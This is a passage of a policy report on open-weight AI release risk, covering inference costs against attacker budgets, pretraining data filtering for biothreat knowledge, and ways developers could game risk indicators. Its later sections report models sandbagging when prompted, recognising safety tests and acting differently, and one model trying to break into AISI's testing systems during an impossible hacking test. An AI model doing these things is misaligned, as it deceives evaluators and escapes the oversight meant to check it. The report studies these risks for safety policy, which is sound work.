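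It also matters which model makes the task cheaper. If a competitor's new model does, the earlier release did not necessarily add to the danger, and its marginal risk may even have fallen. But people can also make the released model itself cheaper to run, by storing its parameters with fewer bits or writing better software, and a developer should count such improvements as part of the hazard of its own release. In NVIDIA's experiments, eight linked desktops with standard software ran a model 3.05 times as fast as one desktop. Software written for these machines raised this to 4.43 times, a gain of 45 percent on the same hardware.

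### When low cost makes harm more likely

Low inference cost could make a model more hazardous because more people could use it, each person could make more attempts, and people could run it where no company can monitor them. How much this matters depends largely on how many queries an attack needs.

Planning a single attack may need few output tokens. An attacker who asked for 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would use 10 million, which cost $30 at Amazon's price for Ergo. Even NVIDIA's desktop cluster would produce that many in less than four days. Reducing the price tenfold would save only $27, far less than laboratory equipment or materials cost, so inference cost is a poor indicator of hazard for this kind of attack.

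Scams and propaganda can need millions of queries. Ten million personalized messages of 1,000 tokens each would require 10 billion tokens, which would cost about $30,000 at Amazon's price. The desktop cluster would need almost five years to write them. A tenfold price cut would make such a campaign affordable for many more people, so cost is a better indicator here. But simple messages don't require a model as capable as Ergo, and *Small models, big threats* found that many harmful campaigns would already run easily on consumer hardware. *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes using two small computers to process millions of tokens a day.

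Finding flaws in software falls between these cases, because an attacker can try many times and check the results automatically. OpenAI estimated 367 attempts per hacking challenge for its fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $520 at Ergo's average of $1.41 per attempt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which success rates on cyber tasks rose with token budgets, so tests with small budgets had underestimated what attackers could do. A developer that tests hacking skills should report how the success rate changes with spending.

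Solaiman and colleagues note that the cost of running a model can deter attackers, especially those who need a lot of output or high-quality output. But the weights stay public, so this protection weakens as prices fall.

### What different attackers can afford

The taxonomy describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The financial tiers are based mainly on what past attacks cost, in 2026 dollars. The last column of the table below uses the server rental price from Mills and Amazon's price for Ergo, and the taxonomy's examples for the two highest tiers.

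| Financial tier | Budget | Past example | What the budget could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 (at most $75) | Up to 34 hours on a rented server for Ergo, or 333 million hosted output tokens |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted bombing of German trains in 2006 | Up to 72 days on the same server |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | A server that can run Ergo |
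| High | $1 million to $10 million | Conti ransomware campaigns | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program (about $69 million) | Pretraining a frontier model |

Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 were in the two lowest tiers. None of those attackers could have bought a server to run Ergo, but even someone in the lowest tier could rent one for a day at today's prices.

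Running one of the largest open-weight models for a short time no longer takes much money, which weakens an argument by Tse and colleagues that the misuse risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Running one takes some skill, but less than modifying it. Tse and colleagues sort people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They describe skilled developers as people who can work with a single server, which is enough to run Ergo. Ordinary users don't modify weights themselves, but they could use a stripped version if someone else hosted it.

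Large-scale fine-tuning costs far more than running a model, so an attacker's budget is a better guide to whether they can fine-tune a model than to whether they can run one. Inference cost also matters for long campaigns. An attacker with the taxonomy's $1,000 budget could use the rented server for a day and a half, while one with its $50,000 budget could use it for more than two months.

The taxonomy warns against judging an attacker by any single attribute. One of its invented profiles is a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and several months to prepare, but less than $1,000. Another is a criminal group of five people with rented infrastructure and $50,000 to $1 million, but with less than a week for the job and limited knowledge of the target.

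The researcher and the criminals could both afford to run Ergo, but they would use it differently. The researcher already knows much of the biology and would mainly benefit from help with planning and logistics. The criminals have more money but less time, so they would benefit from a fast model that can make many attempts at once. If the model became ten times cheaper to run, the criminals would probably benefit more, because the researcher could already afford most of the answers needed.

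## Training-data content and filtering as evidence of safety

Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model because the knowledge behind them is still in the weights. In pretraining filtering, the developer removes hazardous material from the data before first training the model, so an attacker who removes the refusals should find little hazardous knowledge. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the main study, said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

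The content of a model's training data could count as evidence of safety in a release decision. Filtering out hazardous information has resisted attacks for longer than other safeguards, and developers know before training begins what they have removed. But filtering does not guarantee safety, because attackers can train the model on the missing information or put it in the prompt.

### How a filter works

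Hazardous documents are rare, and a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. Developers therefore use a cheap check on everything and a more careful one on whatever it flags. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Experts or an AI model label examples of hazardous and harmless documents.
2. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist drawn from the hazardous examples. Documents with few or no matches stay in the training set.
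3. A classifier, usually a small language model, reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous.
4. The developer removes documents above a chosen threshold and may replace them with harmless ones on related subjects.
5. The developer trains a model from scratch on what remains, ideally alongside an identical model trained on unfiltered data.

A stricter filtering threshold removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary science. A developer may discover that a filter is bad only at the end of a long training run, and Casper and colleagues note that the developer might then have to retrain the model.

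### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested training-data filtering on biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their blocklist had 6,178 terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from scientific papers. They flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. Building and running the full pipeline added less than 1 percent to training compute.

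The strict filter removed every flagged document. The looser one did the same for most of pretraining but used a classifier in the final stage, when the model sees more specialized text. To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used for the safety-gap figures. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25 percent on either version.

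| Training data | Documents removed (main stage, final stage) | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strict filter | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better when they could see the options, perhaps because they could still rule out some wrong answers. Filtering barely changed their general ability. These were weak models, though. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original test, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a leading model.

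O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about biological threats for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The attack used roughly 1,900 times as many tokens as it is estimated to take to remove the refusals of Llama 3.1 405B.

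The difference is much less impressive in dollars. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. That assumes the attacker already has suitable data, and O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover fairly harmless substitutes for what an attacker would want. Nobody knows how much truly hazardous data an attacker would need.

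Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also did not restore the filtered model's missing biothreat knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. A company that adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

Filtering the training data did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no tested combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the abstract.

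The researchers tried to go beyond filtering by training some models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This also failed, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess better.

### Anthropic's more modest result

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code, mathematics or prose. Chen and colleagues measured the effect relative to guessing:

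retained knowledge = (filtered accuracy − guessing accuracy) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − guessing accuracy)

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filter left two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* left 58 percent and the looser one 50 percent when the models could see the answer options. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough.

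Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting hazardous documents, and the most accurate was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against written rules. This was too expensive to use on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Unexpectedly, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one, probably because other AI models had written the documents used to compare the detectors, and real training documents look different. A developer that reports only how well its filter sorts labeled examples has therefore not shown that the filter changes the model.

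They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, which for an open-weight release is the more important question.

### Filtering as models grow

The public experiments of 2026 still used models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, but they tested how the effect changes with size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small show too little dangerous skill to measure. They also removed individual tokens, so a medical sentence could disappear while the rest of the document stayed. They measured the effect in training compute:

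compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict text on the removed topic equally well

For the largest models, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens caused one of over 7,000 times. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, a filtered model could make up the 30-fold slowdown in about a year and a half and the 7,000-fold slowdown in just under four years. This assumes that better training methods help as much with the removed topic as with other topics, which may not be true.

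Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a variation on filtering that the company developed with AE Studio. The model learns each hazardous subject in a separate group of artificial neurons, which the developer can later delete. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out its subject. Models with a deleted group also resisted retraining on a small amount of harmful data about as well as filtered models did. A developer could publish weights without the virology neurons while offering the complete model to vetted biologists on its own servers. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model.

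The least encouraging result comes from specialized biology models, which researchers typically release with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text, with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left their performance on other tasks mostly unchanged. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost only $47 to $79. The sequences are in an established protein database, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that may protect a filtered language model.

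The effect also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between the predicted effects of mutations and laboratory results by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. A developer that reported only the average would have missed that filtering barely reduced accuracy for the influenza family.

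Thinking Machines Lab wrote in July 2026 that reducing specialized dangerous knowledge through data curation was still an active research question.

### From "filtered" to "safe to release"

A developer who concludes from filtering alone that a model is safe to release must assume that the filter caught the hazardous material and that the dangerous skill depends on that material. The developer must also assume that the model can't work out the missing information from the remaining data and that attackers can't supply it later.

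The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a labeled test set. At that rate, about 2,000 would get through if a training set contained 100,000 of them. The labeled documents were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the blocklist could miss more in forum posts, images or text in other languages. Even small amounts of missed material can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

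Filtering out more documents helps only if the hazard comes from knowledge in those documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. They base this partly on models that other researchers had trained without toxic text, which did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training, and it doesn't stop a model from helping with harmful tasks that require no rare knowledge.

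What a model can infer from the data left after filtering is much less certain. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered models became much better at predicting viral mutations. Models trained without proteins labeled as viral still improved 36 percent as much (95 percent interval, 13 to 60 percent). Filtering became "more effective" with size only in that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. The filtered models kept getting better at the hazardous task, so a large filtered model could still be more dangerous than a small unfiltered one.

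The weakest assumption behind treating filtering as evidence of safety is that attackers can't supply the missing information. Most of what a filter removes comes from the public internet, so attackers can usually find it. They can paste it into a prompt, give the model a search tool or use it for fine-tuning. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data for its gpt-oss model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But in the company's worst-case test, a web browser helped to raise the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues cite that test as a case in which filtering was ineffective, although they add that the result may depend on how OpenAI built the filter.

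O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, an attacker could simply read it, so the model would add little. This is only partly convincing, because in the trial by Zhang and others, novices with both a model and the internet were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as those with only the internet. A model can explain a paper that a novice would not understand. But the models in that trial had their full training, so the trial doesn't show how much of the help came from stored knowledge. A filtered model might help less, especially if the user doesn't know what to look for.

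### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

Filtering is most likely to work in biology, where some of the hazardous knowledge is specialized and most users never need it. It is less likely to work for offensive hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes and write working programs already has much of what an attacker needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that large training datasets have made AI systems particularly good at finding vulnerabilities in publicly available code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model from Meta, notes that strong coding ability may allow a model to automate both attacks and defenses.

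Hazardous and harmless text are also harder to separate in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tested a method that marks hazardous documents with a special token instead of deleting them. For biology, general text from Wikipedia was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. For cybersecurity, the researchers also had to add 4,173 cybersecurity documents because, without them, the model was likely to refuse harmless questions.

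The experiment with removable modules included cybersecurity and succeeded, but it measured only how well the model predicted text on the subject. A model that is bad at predicting articles about hacking could still be good at breaking into a computer. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

Reflection AI's Beam is a better guide to how filtering affects a large model. The company kept collections of attack code, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods out of the training data. It then gave Beam 50 hacking challenges from Irregular and described its offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded". There was no unfiltered Beam for comparison, so the filtering may have reduced the model's hacking skills, but it did not eliminate them. Eliminating them might require removing much of what makes Beam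 useful for programming. For cyber risk, a developer's account of its training data should therefore count for much less than the results of hacking tests.

### What outsiders can check

Developers usually don't publish enough for outsiders to check their filtering claims. Casper and colleagues found that model cards often omit how much data was removed and how much computation the filtering used. Most open-weight releases also leave out the datasets and training pipeline, according to Tse and colleagues. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep these details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

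The EU AI Act requires providers, including open-source ones, to summarize their training content, but these summaries offer only limited evidence of safety. Hazardous documents make up a small part of large web collections, so a summary that names the collections could look almost the same whether or not the provider filtered out those documents.

An auditor with confidential access could learn more by taking a random sample of the filtered data and searching it for hazardous documents. If the auditor finds none, the usual 95 percent upper limit on their share is:

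upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of documents in the sample

If an auditor sampled a million documents and found none hazardous, the full training set could still contain up to three hazardous documents per million, or 1,500 in a set of 500 million. The auditor would also have to recognize every hazardous document in the sample and confirm that the developer had trained the model on this data, since a developer could easily make a false claim about it.

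Publishing the removed documents would make the filter easier to check but would also give attackers a ready-made dataset for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld their filtered pretraining data as a precaution.

Testing the weights provides the most direct evidence. An evaluator can ask the model questions about the removed subject without giving it tools, and compare its score with those of models that do equally well on general tests. A model with a low score could still contain the knowledge, so the evaluator should then fine-tune it on harmless text. If the knowledge quickly returns, as it did after circuit breaking, the developer had only suppressed it. Fine-tuning on material about the subject would show how much data and computation an attacker needs to restore whatever is still missing. The evaluator should test each hazardous subject separately,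 because a filter that works for one virus family may fail for another.

These tests measure what the filter achieved, regardless of what the developer says about its data. A regulator could require them before a release without seeing the training set, which would avoid the concerns about copyright and competition.

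## How developers can game each indicator

Developers usually measure release-risk indicators themselves, and they can skip tests, paperwork and perhaps months of waiting if their model falls on the favorable side of a threshold. They can get it there by building a less dangerous model or by gaming the indicator without reducing the danger.

The best-documented case of gaming involves a public leaderboard, where companies wanted high scores, whereas a release test gives them a reason to want low ones. Most of the other methods are possibilities inferred from how the indicators work.

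### Why sharp thresholds invite adjustment

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries. A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about as dangerous as one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵, but European law presumes a systemic risk only for the first. Cutting the first model's compute by 2 percent would barely affect its abilities and could spare the developer many duties. The temptation is strongest near the threshold, because a developer planning to use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to give up four-fifths of that compute to avoid the presumption.

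The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual short version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Researchers found the link between compute and capability in models whose developers had no legal reason to keep compute low. If a law rewards low compute totals, the developers who are best at increasing capability in other ways will tend to end up just below the threshold. Models just below the threshold could then be more dangerous than the older data suggest.

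Organizations can respond strongly to a regulatory threshold. Many French labor rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* reports that many firms have exactly 49. The New Statesman describes a chart in which more firms have 49 employees than 45, followed by a steep drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. *Size-Dependent Regulations* instead estimates a one-time cost of about one average annual salary, plus a small payroll tax. For a firm hiring its fiftieth worker, the one-time cost is about 2 percent of a year's wages, so even a fairly modest cost can produce visible bunching.

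A developer could lower its reported training compute by training less or by underreporting what it used, but only training less might reduce the hazard. Underreporting may be easier, because a developer that trains in its own data center keeps the only records of the run. The reported figures alone wouldn't show which it did, just as a chart of firm sizes can't show whether firms stopped hiring or only reported fewer workers.

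### Parameters and training compute

A limit on total parameters would favor models that reuse their layers, as Inkling 2 Mini does, while a limit on active parameters would favor mixtures of experts. Mixtures of experts also save money, so their popularity isn't evidence of gaming. A developer could also publish a model in parts, with a base model under the limit and an add-on for people to attach after downloading.

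Heim and Koessler consider training compute hard to circumvent because, with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model, which should also be less risky. They regard better algorithms as gradual progress, not a way around the rules. Their argument is convincing for a developer that trains less, but much less so for one that changes what counts toward the total. Cohere warned in 2024 that thresholds could encourage developers to game compute instead of addressing risks.

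A developer could game a compute threshold by splitting a training run. It could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publish the weights, and a cooperating company could continue training with another 2.9 × 10²⁴. The final model would have used 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but each company's run would be below 10²⁵, and the second would be under the European limit of a third of the original compute. A regulator that knew of the arrangement might treat the two runs as one, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold anyway.

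A developer could also shift effort from pretraining to later training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Apart from a small robotics model, no model they knew of used more than about 14 percent as much compute for fine-tuning as for pretraining. A model pretrained with 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still be below 10²⁵ after that much fine-tuning, but it could perform like an unimproved model pretrained with at least 4.4 × 10²⁵. Nearly all developers improve their models after pretraining, so this kind of gaming would be hard to distinguish from ordinary practice.

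Distillation leaves even more room, because a developer has to decide how much of the teacher's work to assign to each student.

Compute estimates for four well-known open-weight models show no sign that their developers aimed just below the European threshold. Developers behaving like the French firms would train models with around 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6ND estimates for Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, Beam and Qwen3-235B-A22B range from 3.0 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. This is weak evidence, because the estimates leave out later training and four models are too few to reveal bunching.

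The Claude models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP are also poor examples of deliberate sizing to stay under the threshold. Anthropic has asked for a threshold ten times lower, an odd request for a company trying to stay out of scope. Developers also had little reason to avoid the 10²⁶ threshold until recently. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported in February 2025 that no known model had crossed it. Deliberate sizing is a plausible response to these laws, but the public figures for these models don't show a case of it.

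### Choosing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately, publish the one that did best and withhold the other scores.

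Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, its 2025 family of open-weight models, and another 16 on a leaderboard for vision. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period, and they suspect that only some providers knew private testing was possible.

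Researchers tested how much a company could gain by submitting several models and keeping the best score. They submitted two identical copies of an open-weight model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points in each direction, so the gap was probably chance, but a company that kept only the higher score would still rank above those four models. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

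Companies can also train on prompts from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a closely related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Performance on other tasks improved little, so most of the gain was specific to the leaderboard.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed that Meta could choose among them but not how many points it gained.

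A developer seeking permission to publish weights could use the same method in reverse and report the lowest score. If a model has probability p of passing a safety test by chance, then:

chance of passing at least once in n independent tests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose models must score below 60 percent, a model's true score is 65, and the test has a random error of 5 points. The model has a 16 percent chance of passing a single test. Its chance of passing at least once rises to 58 percent with five tests and 82 percent with ten. Repeated tests with the same questions share some of their error, so the advantage of retesting would be smaller unless the developer also varied the questions or the version of the model.

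### Low scores on purpose

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must find a flaw in a program and use it to obtain hidden information. If the task was in the training data, the model may produce the attack from memory, and the test no longer shows whether it can discover new flaws.

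Contamination raises scores, so a developer has no reason to want it when testing its own model for dangerous capabilities. But the developer could benefit if the models its own is compared against are contaminated. If existing open-weight models have memorized a virology test, a new model that has not will look weaker by comparison.

A developer can make a model look less capable without saying anything false by using weak elicitation, which means testing the model in ways that don't bring out its full abilities. GLM 5.3 scored about three times as high on a biomedical test with data and tools as it did from memory. A developer could report only the lower score and describe the test accurately. It could also count refusals as failures, which would have given the released version of gpt-oss-120b a score of zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests.

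A more deceptive method is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. The law firm CMS reports in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. A developer could therefore hide such a prompt from the evaluator or train the model to underperform. This finding doesn't show that any developer has done so. CMS adds that AISI had not yet seen models sandbag spontaneously.

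In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on evaluations. A developer who tried sandbagging with an open-weight model would take a considerable risk, since anyone could later run the weights without the hidden instruction to underperform, or fine-tune them, and compare the scores.

Developers can also game a test by deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the result. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on capability thresholds while designing the test, and making them clear enough that experts would agree on whether a model had crossed them. OpenAI kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss private, so outsiders can't confirm that the thresholds stayed the same.

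### Comparisons, attackers, prices and data

The remaining indicators depend on choices that a developer can make in its own favor without falsifying anything.

| Indicator | Choice that favors release | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with existing models | An unusually strong comparison model, or one tested with better tools | A comparison set chosen by an outsider, with equal effort for every model |
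| Worst-case fine-tuning test | A simulated attacker with little money, poor data and few attempts | A published budget and method, followed by an outside attempt |
| Cost per completed task | Expensive hardware or inefficient settings | The cheapest setup an outsider can find |
| Training-data filtering | Removal of only the documents that help with known test questions | New questions on the same subject |

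A developer can change the result by choosing which model to compare against or which test to use. Beam, for example, trailed the best other open-weight model on three biology tests but narrowly led on a fourth. Fine-tuning only some of the models also skews the comparison. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, a cautious choice that tends to make gpt-oss's added risk look higher. A developer that fine-tuned only the rivals would make its own model's added risk look lower. Waiting until a competitor releases a stronger model also improves the comparison, but this isn't gaming, because the added risk really does fall.

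A developer can game a fine-tuning test by simulating a weak attacker, and this can be hard to distinguish from an honest lack of skill. Simple attacks later got past the TAR and SEAM defenses, but nothing suggests that the defenses' designers chose easy tests to mislead anyone. Readers can't tell the difference unless the developer publishes its testing budget and the attacker it assumed, which Thinking Machines didn't do for Inkling.

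Developers have the most figures to choose from when they report the cost of running a model. A developer could truthfully quote the purchase price of a server and leave out that people can rent one by the hour or pay a host by the token. But the same company usually wants customers to know how cheap its model is, and a regulator can compare its advertising with its report. Companies also have a commercial reason not to understate a model's general ability, since few want to publish one that looks weak. They have no such reason to avoid gaming the indicators for dangerous skills and training data.

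A developer could also filter its training data to fit a test. If it removed only the documents that answer a set of public virology questions, the model would score poorly on those questions but could still answer many others on the subject. An evaluator who used the same set would think the filter had worked.

### Models that recognize a test

A score can mislead even if the developer is honest, because many models notice that they are being tested. In 96 percent of AISI's test runs on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

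The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect safety tests, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Another, Kimi K2.6, scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness.

Noticing a test does not necessarily change a model's result. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioral audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how much its results changed, or in which direction.

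*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

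*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which adding one line to a task made Claude Fable 5.2 look better. The task tempted models to cheat, and the added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit OpenAI's finding better than it first appears to. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

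These experiments mostly concern how models tend to behave, which users of an open-weight model can change anyway. Test recognition would be more serious if it led a model to score below its real ability on a dangerous skill. CMS's summary of AISI's work says there was no evidence of models doing this unprompted, but it describes a 2025 report, and the models of late 2026 are better at recognizing tests.

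Models also sometimes cheat to get higher scores. AISI accidentally made one hacking test impossible to solve. The model being tested responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats the amount of cheating it detects as a minimum. Successful cheating could overstate the skill that the test was meant to measure, although evaluators can also learn about a model's hacking ability from an attempt like this one.

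To counter gaming, evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, vary what they tell the model about the tests' purpose, and check whether fine-tuning brings out skills that the first test missed. They can't correct for gaming by adding a fixed number of points to the score.

### Outside tests, audits and re-tests

An outside evaluator can take away many of the developer's choices by picking the comparison models, writing private questions and setting the number of attempts. It also needs the right to publish its findings, which METR only partly had when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Written questions are cheap to run, but a $1 million worst-case fine-tuning test would cost half as much as the final training run of Kimi K2 at 2024 prices. A small company might need a public institute to pay for a test like that.

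Some protections against gaming take little effort. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and set a public limit on how many private versions a developer can test at once, perhaps three. A regulator could require developers to register each dangerous-capability test before running it and to report every result. This would make it much harder to report only the most convenient of ten scores, though a developer could still run unregistered tests in secret.

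Audits suit compute and training data because the evidence is in the developer's records. Checking compute may be easier for small developers, since they often rent their chips from a company that can confirm the total. A data audit is harder for them because it requires preserving the full dataset, showing that the model was trained on it, and giving the auditor confidential access.

Random re-tests can discourage false reports without an inspection of every model. Open-weight models are particularly easy to re-test once they are public. For a company that cares only about money, the deterrent works if:

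chance of a re-test × chance of detection × penalty > savings from gaming

Suppose a re-test always detects gaming, but a regulator re-tests only one model in ten. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for one violation, so the expected penalty would be $100,000. That would not deter a company that saved $1 million by skipping a proper fine-tuning test, unless it also feared for its reputation. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter it, which could bankrupt a small developer, so a fine that rises with revenue would be fairer.

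Using several indicators also makes gaming harder, because a trick that makes a model look less risky on one often leaves the others unchanged. Distillation, for example, can reduce a model's training compute without reducing its test scores. A model that programs very well but does unusually badly on hacking tests deserves closer examination. But every extra measurement takes money and staff, and small developers have the least of both.

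### Duties on developers instead of models

Another remedy is to decide which companies to regulate and apply the duties to all their advanced work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this approach partly because thresholds for individual models become outdated. Rules written before reasoning models appeared would not have covered them, although they were plainly at the frontier. The paper also predicts that "the model" will become a less useful legal unit if developers start adjusting weights continually.

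Regulating the company would make several kinds of gaming pointless. A large developer would gain nothing by splitting a training run or distilling a private teacher model into a smaller student, because its duties would cover both models. It would also have less reason to dispute how to count FLOP.

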